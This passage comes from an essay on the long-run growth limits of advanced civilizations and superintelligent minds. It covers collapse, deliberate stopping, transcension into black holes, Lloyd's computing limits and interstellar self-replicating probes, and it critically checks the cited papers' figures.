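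The mind would also have to build what it invented. In Binder's model of a solar-powered economy, machines could double their numbers in ten days to a month, which would be just about fast enough. But if machines need at least ten days to copy themselves, energy use can double no faster than that. Growth is then exponential at most, so the mind would eventually run short of sunlight or building material, but its deadlines would not shrink to zero.

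### Whether missing a deadline means collapse

A growth equation that predicts infinity must fail at some point, but the failure doesn't have to be a collapse. If resources stop keeping pace with population, growth slows. A collapse needs some further cause, such as dependence on a stock that is running out. A city that draws its water from an underground reservoir can grow well beyond what rain would support, then crash when the reservoir is empty. A mind that runs on sunlight would level off instead, because its supply keeps arriving.

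World population offers a mild precedent for growth ending in another way. Its faster-than-exponential growth ended around 1970 without a global collapse or a collective decision to end it. Wong and Bartlett allowed that a civilization might reach stability by accident, for example if people became so absorbed in virtual worlds that they lost interest in expansion. But if such accidents are possible, burnout and deliberate awakening are not the only likely outcomes.

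Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, objected to reasoning from cities to civilizations, because a pattern at one level often fails at another. For example, countries where people ate more fat seemed to have more breast cancer, but studies of individuals found no such link. Some physical systems are chaotic locally but stable overall. The scaling exponents also vary from place to place. In India crime rises more slowly than population, with an exponent β of 0.87, while in the United States it rises faster.

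Even for cities, this exponent may be the wrong one to use. Bettencourt and colleagues mostly compared different cities at about the same time, but a growth equation describes one city as it gets bigger. *Scaling trajectories of cities* looked at both in Sweden and found that wages rose much more with population when a city grew over time than they did from a smaller city to a larger one. The larger exponent over time doesn't make growth any safer, but the difference means that a table like the one above shouldn't be used to predict a civilization's deadlines.

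Jackson and Criado-Perez also disputed the history. Wong and Bartlett had mentioned Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá as cities that succumbed to internal or external shocks. Jackson and Criado-Perez saw these as local failures, after which other societies reorganized what was left. The Thai kingdoms took up much of Angkor's architecture and religion, Persia absorbed Babylon's administration, and the eastern Roman Empire flourished after the western half fell. Jackson and Criado-Perez concluded that human civilization as a whole has never collapsed. This seems right, but it is weak evidence about the future. Until recently there was no single global civilization that could collapse, and if one had collapsed and never recovered, nobody would be here to study it.

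Their other main point is that societies learn from each other. A country at an early stage of growth can watch what happens to countries further along, and governments can act on research, including Wong and Bartlett's. They thought the Chernobyl accident made nuclear power safer in other countries. Such learning works best when there are many separate societies at different stages. A planet that behaved like one city would have fewer examples to learn from, and a single mind running a whole star system would have none, although it could simulate its options or try them on a small scale.

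Jackson and Criado-Perez needed to show only a reasonable chance of continued growth, and they were careful not to claim that it is likely. Wong and Bartlett were trying to explain why nobody sees any galactic civilizations, and a few exceptions would undermine that explanation. Likewise, even if most civilizations burn out, expansion from Earth would be improbable but not impossible.

In *Save 2050*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) draw on the hypothesis to propose a worldwide forecasting network, in which people and AI systems would register predictions to be combined in simulations and checked against later events. They fear that crises in AI, the economy and the environment could arrive in the same few decades, and they see shared forecasts as a step towards homeostatic awakening. They describe the hypothesis as offering a choice between awakening and migration to other stars, but Wong and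 Bartlett's two outcomes were awakening and collapse. Wong and Bartlett also doubted that new sources of energy could rescue a civilization whose growth kept accelerating.

Zhang and colleagues call the extrapolation from cities contestable, and they add no new evidence for it. If the hypothesis is right, a good forecasting system might give a civilization more time to change course. They also point out that a gloomy forecast could help cause what it predicts if enough people believed it and started grabbing resources or gave up.

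### Whether a fallen civilization could climb again

The astronomer Fred Hoyle thought that a civilization could not recover from collapse and try again. In *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964), quoted in Today in Science History's *One-Shot Quotes*, he argued that industrial civilization had used, or soon would use, the coal, oil and rich metal ores that made its rise possible. Without them, he believed, no later species could get from primitive conditions to high technology, however clever it was. He called this "a one-shot affair" and believed that every planetary system gets only one chance.

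The argument is weaker for metals than for fuel, because mining moves metal without destroying it. The ruins of a modern city would contain steel and copper in a purer form than most ores. Burnt coal can't be reused, and new deposits take millions of years to form. A society starting again could use wood, rivers and wind, and it might still have some books that explained electricity. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to build a first solar panel factory.

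Hoyle was writing about a species developing industry from primitive conditions. A superintelligence with a working solar industry would no longer need coal. It would be unable to rebuild only if it lost so much machinery that the rest could no longer make replacements, and it could guard against this by keeping complete sets of equipment in several places. It also wouldn't have to rediscover anything as long as one copy of its memory survived.

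The argument applies much better to the years before such a mind is self-sufficient. Today's AI depends on a human economy that still runs mostly on fossil fuels. If that economy collapsed after burning the easily reached fuel, its survivors might never get back to building computers, and growth would end on Earth because no one could use the resources in the rest of the solar system. Even then, Hoyle's "one chance" may be too strong, because the Sun has a billion or so steady years left, which is long enough for new coal to form.

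### Choosing to stop

In the peaceful version of this view, growth ends without a collapse. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) pointed out in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* that resource use on Earth cannot grow exponentially forever, because the planet has a fixed mass and receives sunlight at a nearly constant rate. A civilization has to slow down or collapse. They argued that the same may be true across a galaxy. If so, the absence of visible aliens is evidence only against fast-growing civilizations, and slower ones could exist without having reached us yet. They cited the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, whose population did not grow exponentially, as evidence that intelligent beings can live without such growth.

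A society's choice not to expand does not bind its neighbours. Over the centuries, San peoples have lost most of their land to farmers and herders whose numbers grew faster. In a solar system of billions of independent minds, a few could leave even if nearly all were content to stay, because a launch would take only a tiny share of a star's power. The whole system would stay at home only if everyone agreed to stay indefinitely or someone enforced a rule against leaving.

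Haqq-Misra and Baum said a slow-growing humanity could still settle the galaxy, and they allowed that exponential growth might be safe until a civilization had filled its solar system. The limits on a planet are much tighter than those on a star system. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* cites an estimate by Balbi and Lingam that waste heat from energy use growing at 1 percent a year would make Earth uninhabitable in about 1,000 years, whatever the source of the energy. People would have to stop the growth or move it off Earth, and machines that need no air or water could move it to Mercury.

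*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) also objects that limits at home can keep a civilization there only if they take effect before it starts settling other stars. If very little can travel between stars, each colony has to live on its own resources, so the failure of one need not bring down the others. The home system could then collapse completely while its colonies went on founding new ones.

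A civilization might also stop expanding because its needs have a ceiling. Centauri Dreams reports on a 2024 paper in which Ravi Kopparapu and colleagues imagined a population of 30 billion with a high standard of living and found that it would use far less energy than the sunlight falling on its planet. Kopparapu concluded that such civilizations might expand to a few nearby stars but have no reason to fill a galaxy. Simple arithmetic supports the energy finding. At 75 gigajoules per person per year, which other researchers consider enough for a good life, 30 billion people would need about 7 × 10¹³ watts, less than four times what humanity uses now and about one part in 2,400 of the sunlight reaching Earth.

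Whether a superintelligence would ever stop growing depends on what it wants. A mind meant only to look after those 30 billion people could do so without leaving Earth, except as needed to protect them, while one that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible could use every star it could get. We can infer little from human needs about which kind anyone will build. The designers might prefer the first kind and impose limits on it, and one mind in firm control of a solar system might stick to a decision more reliably than any human society has. Growth would then end at home by choice, even though the resources to continue were available.

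### What the thousand-year scenarios can show

The most systematic attempt to imagine stable futures is a series of papers titled *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*. In the first (2024), Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu listed possible economies (scarcity or plenty), governments (rule by one, few, all or none) and social structures (hierarchical or distributed). They discarded the combinations that contradicted themselves and matched the rest with possible technologies. This gave them ten scenarios for around the year 3000, and they added detail to each by working out what its people would need.

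In three of the ten, energy use has levelled off above today's level. Two have stabilized after a collapse, and one swings between growth and collapse. The other four are still growing, but only one grows at close to the 1 percent a year that Kardashev assumed in 1964. So a civilization's politics, economy and technology can be consistent with one another without continued growth. This is a fair objection to treating endless growth as a law of nature.

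The scenarios cannot show how likely growth is to stop. Haqq-Misra and colleagues say they make no claim about which futures are more probable, so an outcome in six of the ten scenarios does not have a 60 percent chance of happening. A 2025 *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* paper also states that all ten scenarios assume humans have stayed within the solar system, so they can't be evidence that civilizations stay at home.

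All ten also fall below the luminosity limit, which Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis put at roughly

E_max ≈ 10^13.4 × R^1.5

where E_max is the most starlight a civilization could capture within a region, in joules a year, and R is the region's radius in metres. This might look like a sign of restraint, but anything that runs on starlight must stay below the limit, including a civilization that wants all the energy it can get. The distance below it is more informative, and that depends on how the scenarios' energy figures were calculated.

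Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis added collapse to ten scenarios in the 2026 instalment of *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*. They gave each scenario a stock of resources that shrinks by a fixed amount every year, and in some cases a yearly chance of disaster. When the stock runs out or disaster strikes, the civilization loses part of its technology, lies dormant for some decades and restarts with a fraction of its original stock. They ran each scenario 200 times over 1,000 years. Seven collapsed in every run, including two that the 2024 paper had described as stable.

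These results mostly follow from the simulation's inputs, which the paper describes as assumptions and not observations. In one scenario, a civilization starts with 900 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it should run out after 692 years, and the average first collapse in the simulation came at about 689. Two of the three survivors use up nothing and face no disasters, so they cannot collapse. The simulation also doesn't test Hoyle's argument that a fallen civilization would have too little left to restart, because every civilization in it gets back at least about a tenth of its original stock after each collapse.

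Blanco and colleagues found that the rate of depletion and the share of resources recovered after a collapse usually mattered most, while the amount of technology that survived made almost no difference. But technology in their model has no effect on resources, so a civilization never uses it to find new supplies or make old ones last longer. One would expect a superintelligence to do those things first.

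The scenario that runs out of resources after 689 years is the one about AI, "Deus Ex Machina", which is also the fast-growing exception in the 2024 paper. In it, a civilization of machines spreads from Mercury to the edge of the solar system, leaves Earth to the humans, and sends out faster-than-light missions. It has parts of a Dyson swarm, which should give it a steady flow of sunlight, but in the 2026 simulation its resources are a stock that runs out.

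Its energy use is just as hard to interpret. The 2024 paper gives it a population of 2 × 10¹⁴ and assigns each member the same 75 gigajoules a year that a human needs for a good life. That totals about 10²⁵ joules a year, some 200 million times less than the luminosity limit for a region that size. Elsewhere, the paper describes the same swarm as capturing a large fraction of the Sun's energy. These two descriptions cannot both be right, and the lower figure comes from assuming that machines would need no more energy than people do.

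## The view that growth turns inward

A mind that wanted to keep growing could at first get more computing out of each gram of matter it already had, without needing more territory. The futurist John Smart thinks all advanced civilizations take this path and keep to it. He calls his idea the transcension hypothesis, because he expects them eventually to leave the observable universe.

### Smart's hypothesis

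In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), Smart argued that civilizations move into "inner space" by finding ways to do more with less space, time, energy and matter, a trend he calls STEM compression. As they get denser and faster, they approach the conditions of a black hole, an object so compact that not even light can escape it, and Smart thinks all civilizations eventually reach this state.

Smart bases his claim that all civilizations turn inward on an analogy with biology. In *Evo Devo Universe?*, he separates evolutionary processes, which are creative and hard to predict, from developmental ones, which reliably reach the same result. Identical twins differ in many small ways but go through the same stages of life at about the same ages. Smart thinks civilizations could likewise vary enormously in their art, beliefs and science while all moving inward. He considers a civilization that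 stayed in ordinary space a "developmental failure", and he expects such failures to be very rare among mature civilizations, as they are late in an organism's development.

Smart also suggests why a civilization might not send out probes or messages before it transcends. Whoever received them would learn the sender's ideas and develop less independently. If advanced civilizations meet after transcending and learn from their differences, each early message leaves them with less to learn. He thinks they might come to regard sending one as wrong.

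The analogy with an embryo holds only if our universe had ancestors too. An embryo develops predictably because it inherited instructions from ancestors that survived and reproduced. Smart relies on speculation by a few cosmologists that universes reproduce, perhaps through black holes, and that selection favours those that reproduce best. No observation supports this so far. Unless universes do evolve this way, STEM compression is only a trend and could stop. In a 2021 essay, Smart left the proof to "some future network science".

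### Measuring civilizations by how small they can work

In 1998, the cosmologist John Barrow inverted the Kardashev scale, ranking civilizations by the smallest things they can control. The levels below come from Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2023), and the human examples are illustrations.

| Level | What the civilization controls | Nearest human example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Objects about its own size | Hand tools |
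| II | Genes | Gene editing |
| III | Molecules | Making drugs |
| IV | Individual atoms | Moving atoms with a fine needle |
| V | Atomic nuclei | Nuclear reactors |
| VI | Elementary particles | Particle accelerators |
| Omega | Space and time themselves | None |

Humans can do something at six of the seven levels, but most of it is crude. A reactor, for example, splits nuclei in bulk but cannot assemble them one by one into a machine.

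The philosopher Clément Vidal considers the Barrow and Kardashev scales together and argues that advanced civilizations would be drawn to black holes for energy and for the density of computing they might allow. He also points out that there is more to explore below the human scale than above it. The observable universe is about 27 orders of magnitude larger than a person, while the Planck length, where present theories of space and time stop working, is about 35 orders of magnitude smaller.

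As far as anyone knows, not all of those 35 orders of magnitude are usable. Atoms are 10 orders smaller than a person and nuclei are 15. Physicists know of no stable structures to build with in the 20 orders below nuclei. Vidal's comparison shows how much remains unknown at small scales, but it doesn't show that there is room there for a civilization.

### The limits of a one-kilogram computer

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the most that physics would allow from a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system can change from one distinct state to another, and the limit depends only on its energy:

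operations per second ≤ 2E / (πħ)

Here E is the energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A kilogram of mass is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The ceiling for ordinary computing at room temperature on the Sun's whole output was about 10⁴⁶. Lloyd counted simpler operations, each changing a single bit, but even allowing for that, his kilogram could compute thousands of times faster than the swarm.

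All the machine's mass would have become radiation at about 600 million degrees, and Lloyd thought the problem of containing it made the limit unlikely to be reached. Correcting errors would be another problem because it produces heat. A one-litre box at that temperature gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun. Without a fresh supply of energy, it would radiate away its whole kilogram in less than a billionth of a second. Even at that rate of cooling, it could correct only about one error in every five billion operations. A computer this dense could therefore need as much power as a star produces, unless it made almost no errors.

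Lloyd then imagined squeezing the kilogram further, until it became a black hole. Its energy would stay the same, and so would its maximum computing speed, but its memory would shrink from about 10³¹ bits to 4 × 10¹⁶. Communication would be fast, since a signal could cross the black hole in about the time it took to change a bit. The black hole would also evaporate, because black holes give off a glow called Hawking radiation, which is faint for large ones but so intense for small ones that they soon disappear. Lloyd estimated that this one would last about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, long enough for 10³² operations, and would release as much energy as a 21-megaton bomb.

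The densest computer isn't the best one for every purpose. In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, the physicist Dan Roberts calls black holes in some sense the largest computers and maybe the fastest. But the user also has to get an answer out, and nobody knows how to program a black hole or decode its output. Most physicists now think that information does escape in Hawking radiation, though thoroughly scrambled. A black hole as heavy as the Sun would take around 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate.

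### Black holes as cold stores and power stations

Large black holes are more promising as places to dump waste heat. A black hole gets colder as its mass rises, and one with the Sun's mass is at about 6 × 10⁻⁸ K. Since the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, erasing a bit could in principle take some 40 million times less energy if the heat went into that hole instead of the cosmic background. The process would be slow, because radiation that cold has wavelengths of many kilometres and carries little power.

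A hole with twice the mass is half as warm, so each joule can pay for twice as many erasures. It also comes from twice as much matter, with twice as many joules in it. The total number of erasures therefore grows as the square of the mass:

erasures ∝ energy / temperature ∝ M / (1/M) = M²

This works only for holes heavier than about half the Moon, since lighter ones are warmer than the cosmic background.

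Black holes are also efficient sources of energy. Gas spiralling into one heats up and shines, releasing between 6 and 42 percent of its mass as energy, depending on how fast the hole spins, compared with 0.7 percent for hydrogen fusion. Astronomers see this infalling gas shine in X-ray binaries, in which a black hole or another collapsed star pulls gas from a companion. A civilization could also draw on the energy of a spinning hole's rotation, which accounts for up to 29 percent of the hole's mass.

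In *Artificial Singularity Power*, the aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin (2019) proposed using Hawking radiation instead. He considered artificial black holes of 10⁸ to 10¹¹ kilograms, which would be smaller than a proton. The lightest would shine roughly a million times as brightly as the heaviest but last roughly a billionth as long. Nobody knows how to make one, and something so small would be difficult to fuel. Zubrin suggested propelling starships as one use, so one of the technologies that Smart expects to draw civilizations inward might also carry them outward.

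Getting a large black hole might require interstellar travel anyway. The Sun is too light to become one, and the nearest known example, Gaia BH1, is about 1,600 light-years away. A civilization that stayed home would have to make its own. Turning Earth into a black hole, for example, would require crushing it to less than two centimetres across.

### Where Smart goes beyond the physics

Smart lists several more attractions of black holes, including "forward time travel", the merging of civilizations, and the creation of new universes. The first is real, since clocks run slower close to a black hole and a mind there would see the outside universe age quickly. But that mind would think slowly, as measured from outside. If it wanted to compute faster than a rival, it should keep its computers well away from the hole.

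Smart uses the slowing of time near black holes to explain how civilizations could meet. He cites speculation by a few astrophysicists that black-hole-like places might let us "instantly" connect with every other civilization that had reached one, because a very long wait for black holes to merge might seem short from close by. Detectors on Earth have recorded many such mergers since 2015. But the accelerating expansion of the universe will carry most galaxies permanently out of each other's reach, so their black holes will never meet. At most, civilizations from the Milky Way and its close neighbours could meet this way, and no known process would let a mind survive the merger.

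There is no accepted theory of how to create a universe, and no evidence that anyone who created one could enter it or get anything back from it. Lloyd's limits and the energy figures hold whether or not Smart is right about creating universes. They give several reasons to find black holes attractive, but they don't show that every intelligence would end up at one.

### Miniaturization as the better investment

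In his 2011 essay *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, Jacob Cannell made an economic case for turning inward that doesn't depend on destiny. He began with the idea that a mind like a human brain, built from electronic circuits, might run a million times faster than the original and experience a year every thirty seconds. A voyage to another star would seem unimaginably long to such a mind.

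Readers objected that a mind that lives for millions of subjective years could also be patient, or could slow itself down for the journey. Cannell answered that economics mattered more than speed. Starships need enormous amounts of energy, and even a successful voyage might take hundreds of years to double a population, while better chips could double it every few years.

The difference is very large if both rates continue. Suppose a voyage takes 100 years and doubles a mind's capacity, while improvements at home double it every two years. By the end of the voyage, a mind that stayed at home would have 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times its original capacity. Cannell's point about speed adds little to this comparison, since faster thought makes both the voyage and the wait for new chips feel longer. He calculated that at a billion times human speed, a hardware generation that took only eight hours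 would feel like a million years.

One commenter replied that minds running a million times faster would soon, in calendar time, exhaust Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of components on a chip. Competition for resources would then begin, and whoever had left for the stars first would have the most. A civilization that waited could build better ships but would find the territory already taken.

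Cannell asked in return why acceleration should ever end, when it had been the pattern of all history. Cannell suggested that civilizations millions of times larger than ours might engineer space and time, open wormholes or create matter from nothing. Another commenter parodied the argument by asking why sigmoid growth should ever stop, since it too had been the pattern of all history. A sigmoid curve rises steeply, then levels off. Its early part looks almost exactly like exponential growth, so no one can tell from a record of past acceleration which of the two curves they are on.

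Known physics is better evidence. In the same discussion of *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a third commenter pointed out that only so much data fits into a small space unless relativity is wrong. The possibility that relativity is wrong or incomplete in some way that matters isn't a reason to expect growth to stay local. Undiscovered physics could just as well make distant matter more valuable, for example by providing a practical way to compute with large black holes.

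### How long inward growth could last

Lloyd's limit allows a rough estimate of how long inward growth could continue. A modern AI chip, with its mounting, weighs around a kilogram and does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The limit is about 35 orders of magnitude higher, or about 116 doublings. At one doubling every two years, a civilization would reach it in about 230 years. Lloyd made a similar calculation using the computers of 2000 and got 250 years. In *The future of growth*, Vinding gives Lloyd's figures as one reason exponential growth in technology must end relatively soon.

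| Time per doubling | Time to reach Lloyd's limit |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 years |
| 2 years | 230 years |
| 1,000 years | 116,000 years |
| 1 million years | 116 million years |

Even the slowest of these rates would leave the Sun with most of a billion steady years. Inward growth therefore has a limit that a civilization could reach while its star was still shining normally. It would have far better computers by then, but it would still face the question of whether it could expand any further.

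The practical limit is probably much closer than Lloyd's. Ordinary chips can become only about 6.5 orders of magnitude more efficient before they reach the Landauer limit, which is 22 doublings, or 44 years at the same pace. Going further requires reversible computing, which tends to need more hardware for each unit of work. A mind at that stage might want more matter long before it learned to make anything out of nuclei.

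Progress might also be uneven. After many easy improvements, a mind could get stuck on a difficult one for thousands of years. Extra matter and energy would still be useful for ordinary computing and for experiments that might help solve the problem. Some of those experiments could be very large. Physicists build bigger accelerators to study smaller particles, so even advancing on the Barrow scale may require advancing on the Kardashev scale.

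### Inward and outward growth as seen from outside and inside

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguishes two kinds of growth in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers. This stops when the matter has become computronium, the best computer that physics allows for a given amount of matter. In an outward explosion, computers of fixed efficiency take over more and more matter until none remains within reach.

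To people outside, an inward explosion might be harmless and soon incomprehensible. They could record the machines' activity and replay it in slow motion for a while, but would fall further and further behind. Hutter adds that perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise, so a very advanced society might look like noise from outside. Observers could still measure its temperature, and might take it for an unusual physical object. An outward explosion would be much harder to ignore, because the machines would want the matter that people were using. People might flee, but they could not outrun an expansion that approached the speed of light.

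If extra computing sped up every mind in a virtual society and its surroundings equally, the minds' lives would feel the same as before, though the outside world would seem to slow almost to a halt. If the extra computing were used to create more minds, each one would be no cleverer. Hutter concludes that a society could increase its computing enormously without anyone, inside or outside, observing an explosion of intelligence.

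This matters for the inward view because Smart and Cannell mostly count capacity, and capacity could be used for several things. A mind that wanted more thoughts per second could get them just by becoming denser. One that wanted a larger population, or a copy of itself somewhere safe from a local disaster, would have other reasons to want matter.

Hutter also expects minds to keep wanting more. In a society of many competing minds, those that aim to get more computing will tend to spread and the others will tend to disappear, so whatever resources exist will quickly be in use and scarce again. Better efficiency doesn't end this competition, because a mind with efficient programs and more hardware beats one with only efficient programs. Hutter allows for exceptions. A society with a single mind or a very powerful world government, for example, could stop at computronium if it wished.

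Intelligence might have an upper limit. In noughts and crosses, a player who never loses can't get any better. Hutter's mathematical theory includes a most intelligent possible agent, called AIXI, but it would need infinite computing power, so a real mind could only get closer to it. The gains might become tiny, but he points out that a tiny advantage could decide a contest between near-equals, as a fraction of a second does in a race. Competing minds could therefore keep collecting matter long after the extra matter had stopped making them noticeably cleverer.

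### Whether density replaces territory

Cannell's comparison treats the two kinds of growth as alternatives. For a small civilization with a tight budget they are, and he is right that humanity gains more today from better chips than it would from a starship. But a mind's capacity C is the product of two things:

C = ρM

Here ρ is the computing a mind gets from each kilogram of matter, and M is the number of kilograms. Each time ρ doubles, every additional kilogram adds twice as much computing, so a mind that had perfected its computers would gain more from a second star than a mind with less efficient ones. It could also send improved designs to its colonies by radio, so they would not be stuck with the technology they left with. The case for acquiring more matter is even stronger near the black-hole end of Smart's path. Because of the M² rule, merging two equal black holes would double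 the total erasures available to their owners. One of Cannell's commenters used this rule to argue that civilizations would do better to cooperate than to race each other for resources. That may be so, but they would first have to bring the matter together by moving stars' worth of it across space.

Leaving would also require little sacrifice from a mind that uses a whole star. Diverting a billionth of its power to a starship would barely slow the improvement of its computers at home, and would cause no delay once those computers had stopped improving.

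Both kinds of growth have happened together so far, since computing has become far more efficient and total energy use has still gone up. Hutter describes today's technological growth as both inward and outward, because computers are becoming faster and more numerous. But he sees people turning from new places to virtual worlds, partly because the remaining places, the deep sea and space, are expensive to reach, although that expense can change.

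A few dissenters would be enough to break the pattern of inward growth, just as they would break a shared decision to stop growing. A commenter on Cannell's essay raised this objection. Smart's biological analogy can't easily rule out such dissenters, because cells in mature organisms do sometimes escape the controls on growth, and a single one can multiply until it kills the body.

### What would count against Smart

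Smart named observations that could test his idea. He predicted that every civilization's early radio, radar and television signals would stop "without exception" as it passed through its technological singularity and machines replaced biological life. Later, its planet would also disappear from view. Astronomers might then find a "galactic transcension zone", an inner ring of the galaxy where older civilizations have already disappeared and planets with signs of life are unusually scarce.

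An ancient civilization that was still broadcasting would contradict the first prediction. So would a long-lived civilization spread across a galaxy. Astronomers could establish its minimum age fairly easily, because nothing travels faster than light, and a civilization that started at the centre of the Milky Way would need at least 50,000 years to fill it. Smart could not easily call that a brief youthful phase, given how quickly he expects civilizations to turn inward. Smaller finds would be harder to interpret, because he allows for short broadcasts and some engineering by young civilizations in small parts of a few galaxies, and he can describe an occasional older civilization that does the same as a developmental failure. Astronomers would have to find that such failures were common to refute him.

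The missing planets are a weaker test. A shortage of living planets near the centre of the galaxy could have another cause, such as the greater number of exploding stars there. Finding no shortage would count against Smart only if civilizations were common to begin with. If only one living planet in a million ever produced a civilization, all of those planets could vanish without noticeably changing the survey results.

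## The view that growth continues to other stars and galaxies

A mind that had used up the matter around its own star could look for more around other stars. In 1980, Frank Tipler proposed using self-replicating probes to avoid the enormous energy needed to carry factories and supplies across interstellar space. He built on the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of machines that copy themselves. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) explains that such probes use local material, so the senders would have to supply only the first.

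The probes would probably find suitable material. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, points to rocky debris falling onto several white dwarfs, the burnt-out remains of stars like the Sun. The debris is mostly oxygen, magnesium, silicon and iron, much like our own asteroids, so a machine designed to mine in the solar system might work there with few changes. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, suggests that differences in habitability, which could slow biological settlers, would hinder machines much less.

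Some writers on AI expect a superintelligence to expand to other stars and galaxies. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI that repurposes stars and spreads far into the universe. They call the particular technologies speculative in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, but think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of physics. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI, thinks a civilization of superhuman AI agents would probably, within a year or two, develop spacecraft that travel near the speed of light.

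Epoch AI complains that people rarely work out how hard such technologies would be to build. The most striking attempt it cites is a plan for reaching every galaxy within range.

### The plan in *Eternity in six hours*

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) uses exploratory engineering, which means asking what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. It assumes that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task that people can do. The method has had successes, such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. But Epoch AI, which gives this example, admits that it chose the example because the method worked in that case.

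Armstrong and Sandberg distinguish the replicator, which lands and copies itself, from the probe, which is everything sent from home, including the braking rocket. Their upper limit for the replicator is 500 tonnes, the weight of a fusion-powered design that Robert Freitas published in 1980, which would have taken 500 years to copy itself. At the other extreme is an acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into an oak tree that makes more acorns. They settled on 30 grams, including an AI and manipulator arms. Data would take up little of that, since a gram of DNA can hold about 10²¹ bits, nearly half of their estimate of all humanity's data. Freitas later considered probes no larger than sewing needles, according to Centauri Dreams.

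The replicator has to stop when it arrives, and the plan uses a rocket for that. The launch mass m₀ depends on the final mass m₁ as follows:

m₀ = m₁ × e^(artanh(v/c) / s)

Here v is the speed the rocket has to lose, c is the speed of light, and s is the effective speed of the exhaust as a fraction of c. The function artanh is almost equal to v/c at low speeds but grows without limit as v approaches c. Armstrong and Sandberg's values for s are 0.567 for antimatter, 0.084 for fusion and 0.040 for fission. Because s is in an exponent, it makes a huge difference to the mass needed to stop 30 grams:

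| Speed to lose | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 0.08 kg | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
| 80% | 0.2 kg | 14 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 99% | 3 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | 1.5 times Jupiter |

"Eternity in Six Hours" considers an antimatter probe at 99 percent of light speed, a fusion probe at 80 percent and a fission probe at 50 percent, with their masses rounded up. For the most distant galaxies, it adds a probe with almost no rocket. The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it, so a probe on a long enough trip might need little braking.

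The energy would come from a Dyson swarm made from Mercury. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, would make iron reflectors half a millimetre thick. Machines would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface and use a tenth of the energy to throw material into space. They would turn that material into more collectors, which would beam energy back to the mine. Under these assumptions, the machines would dismantle the whole planet in 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four.

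Fixed installations would launch the probes, perhaps with magnetic coils or lasers, so the probes would need no fuel to accelerate. Earlier models mostly had colonists hop from star to star, but Armstrong and Sandberg would send probes straight to each galaxy, since a longer trip takes more time but hardly any more energy. On arrival, a replicator would build a swarm of its own and launch probes at the surrounding stars, so two or three stages would reach nearly every star within range.

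| Speed | Braking | Probe | Galaxies reached | Probes launched | Total energy (joules) | Time at the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 231 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 165 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ | 2.3 hours |
| 99% | None | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 165 billion | 9.1 × 10²⁸ | 24 minutes |

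The estimated times assume a swarm of solar collectors that turns a third of the Sun's light into useful energy and a launcher that wastes half of that energy. Faster probes can reach more galaxies because the expansion of the universe gradually carries distant galaxies out of range.

The online preprint has two errors. In one place it gives the greatest distance as 4.09 megaparsecs, but the correct figure, which the calculation uses, is 4.09 gigaparsecs, or about 13 billion light-years. It also gives the kinetic energy of the one-kilogram probe as 5.47 × 10¹⁸ joules, which is ten times too high, although the total energy for those probes is correct.

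### What the six hours depends on

The energy required is proportional to the replicator's mass. If the replicator weighed 500 tonnes, the six hours in the fusion case would become 11,400 years. Each probe would weigh 250 million tonnes at launch, nearly all of it braking fuel, and would need the swarm's output for four minutes. Armstrong and Sandberg call 11,400 years insignificant on a cosmic scale. That's fair, but launching the probes would take all of a star's power for longer than recorded history, so a civilization could no longer do it as a side project.

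Speed matters even more. Their masses imply that a 20-kilogram fusion probe could stop from half the speed of light, and launching two at each of the 116 million galaxies within range would take about one second of solar output. With 500-tonne replicators, the launches would take 200 days of solar output. So a civilization that settled for 15 percent of the galaxies reachable at 80 percent of light speed could use about 20,000 times less energy. Because of the same exponent, halving the energy that the fusion rocket gets from its fuel would make the probe for the 80 percent case about 220 times heavier.

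Armstrong and Sandberg identify rocket efficiency and dust as the weakest parts of their design. They assume that a probe can survive an impact as energetic as a grenade blast. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain of dust weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram hits that hard. To get one probe through, a civilization would have to launch

R = e^(dAρ)

probes, where d is the distance, A is the area of the probe's front and ρ is the number of dangerous grains in each unit of volume. For the most distant galaxies R comes to 31, which they round up to 40.

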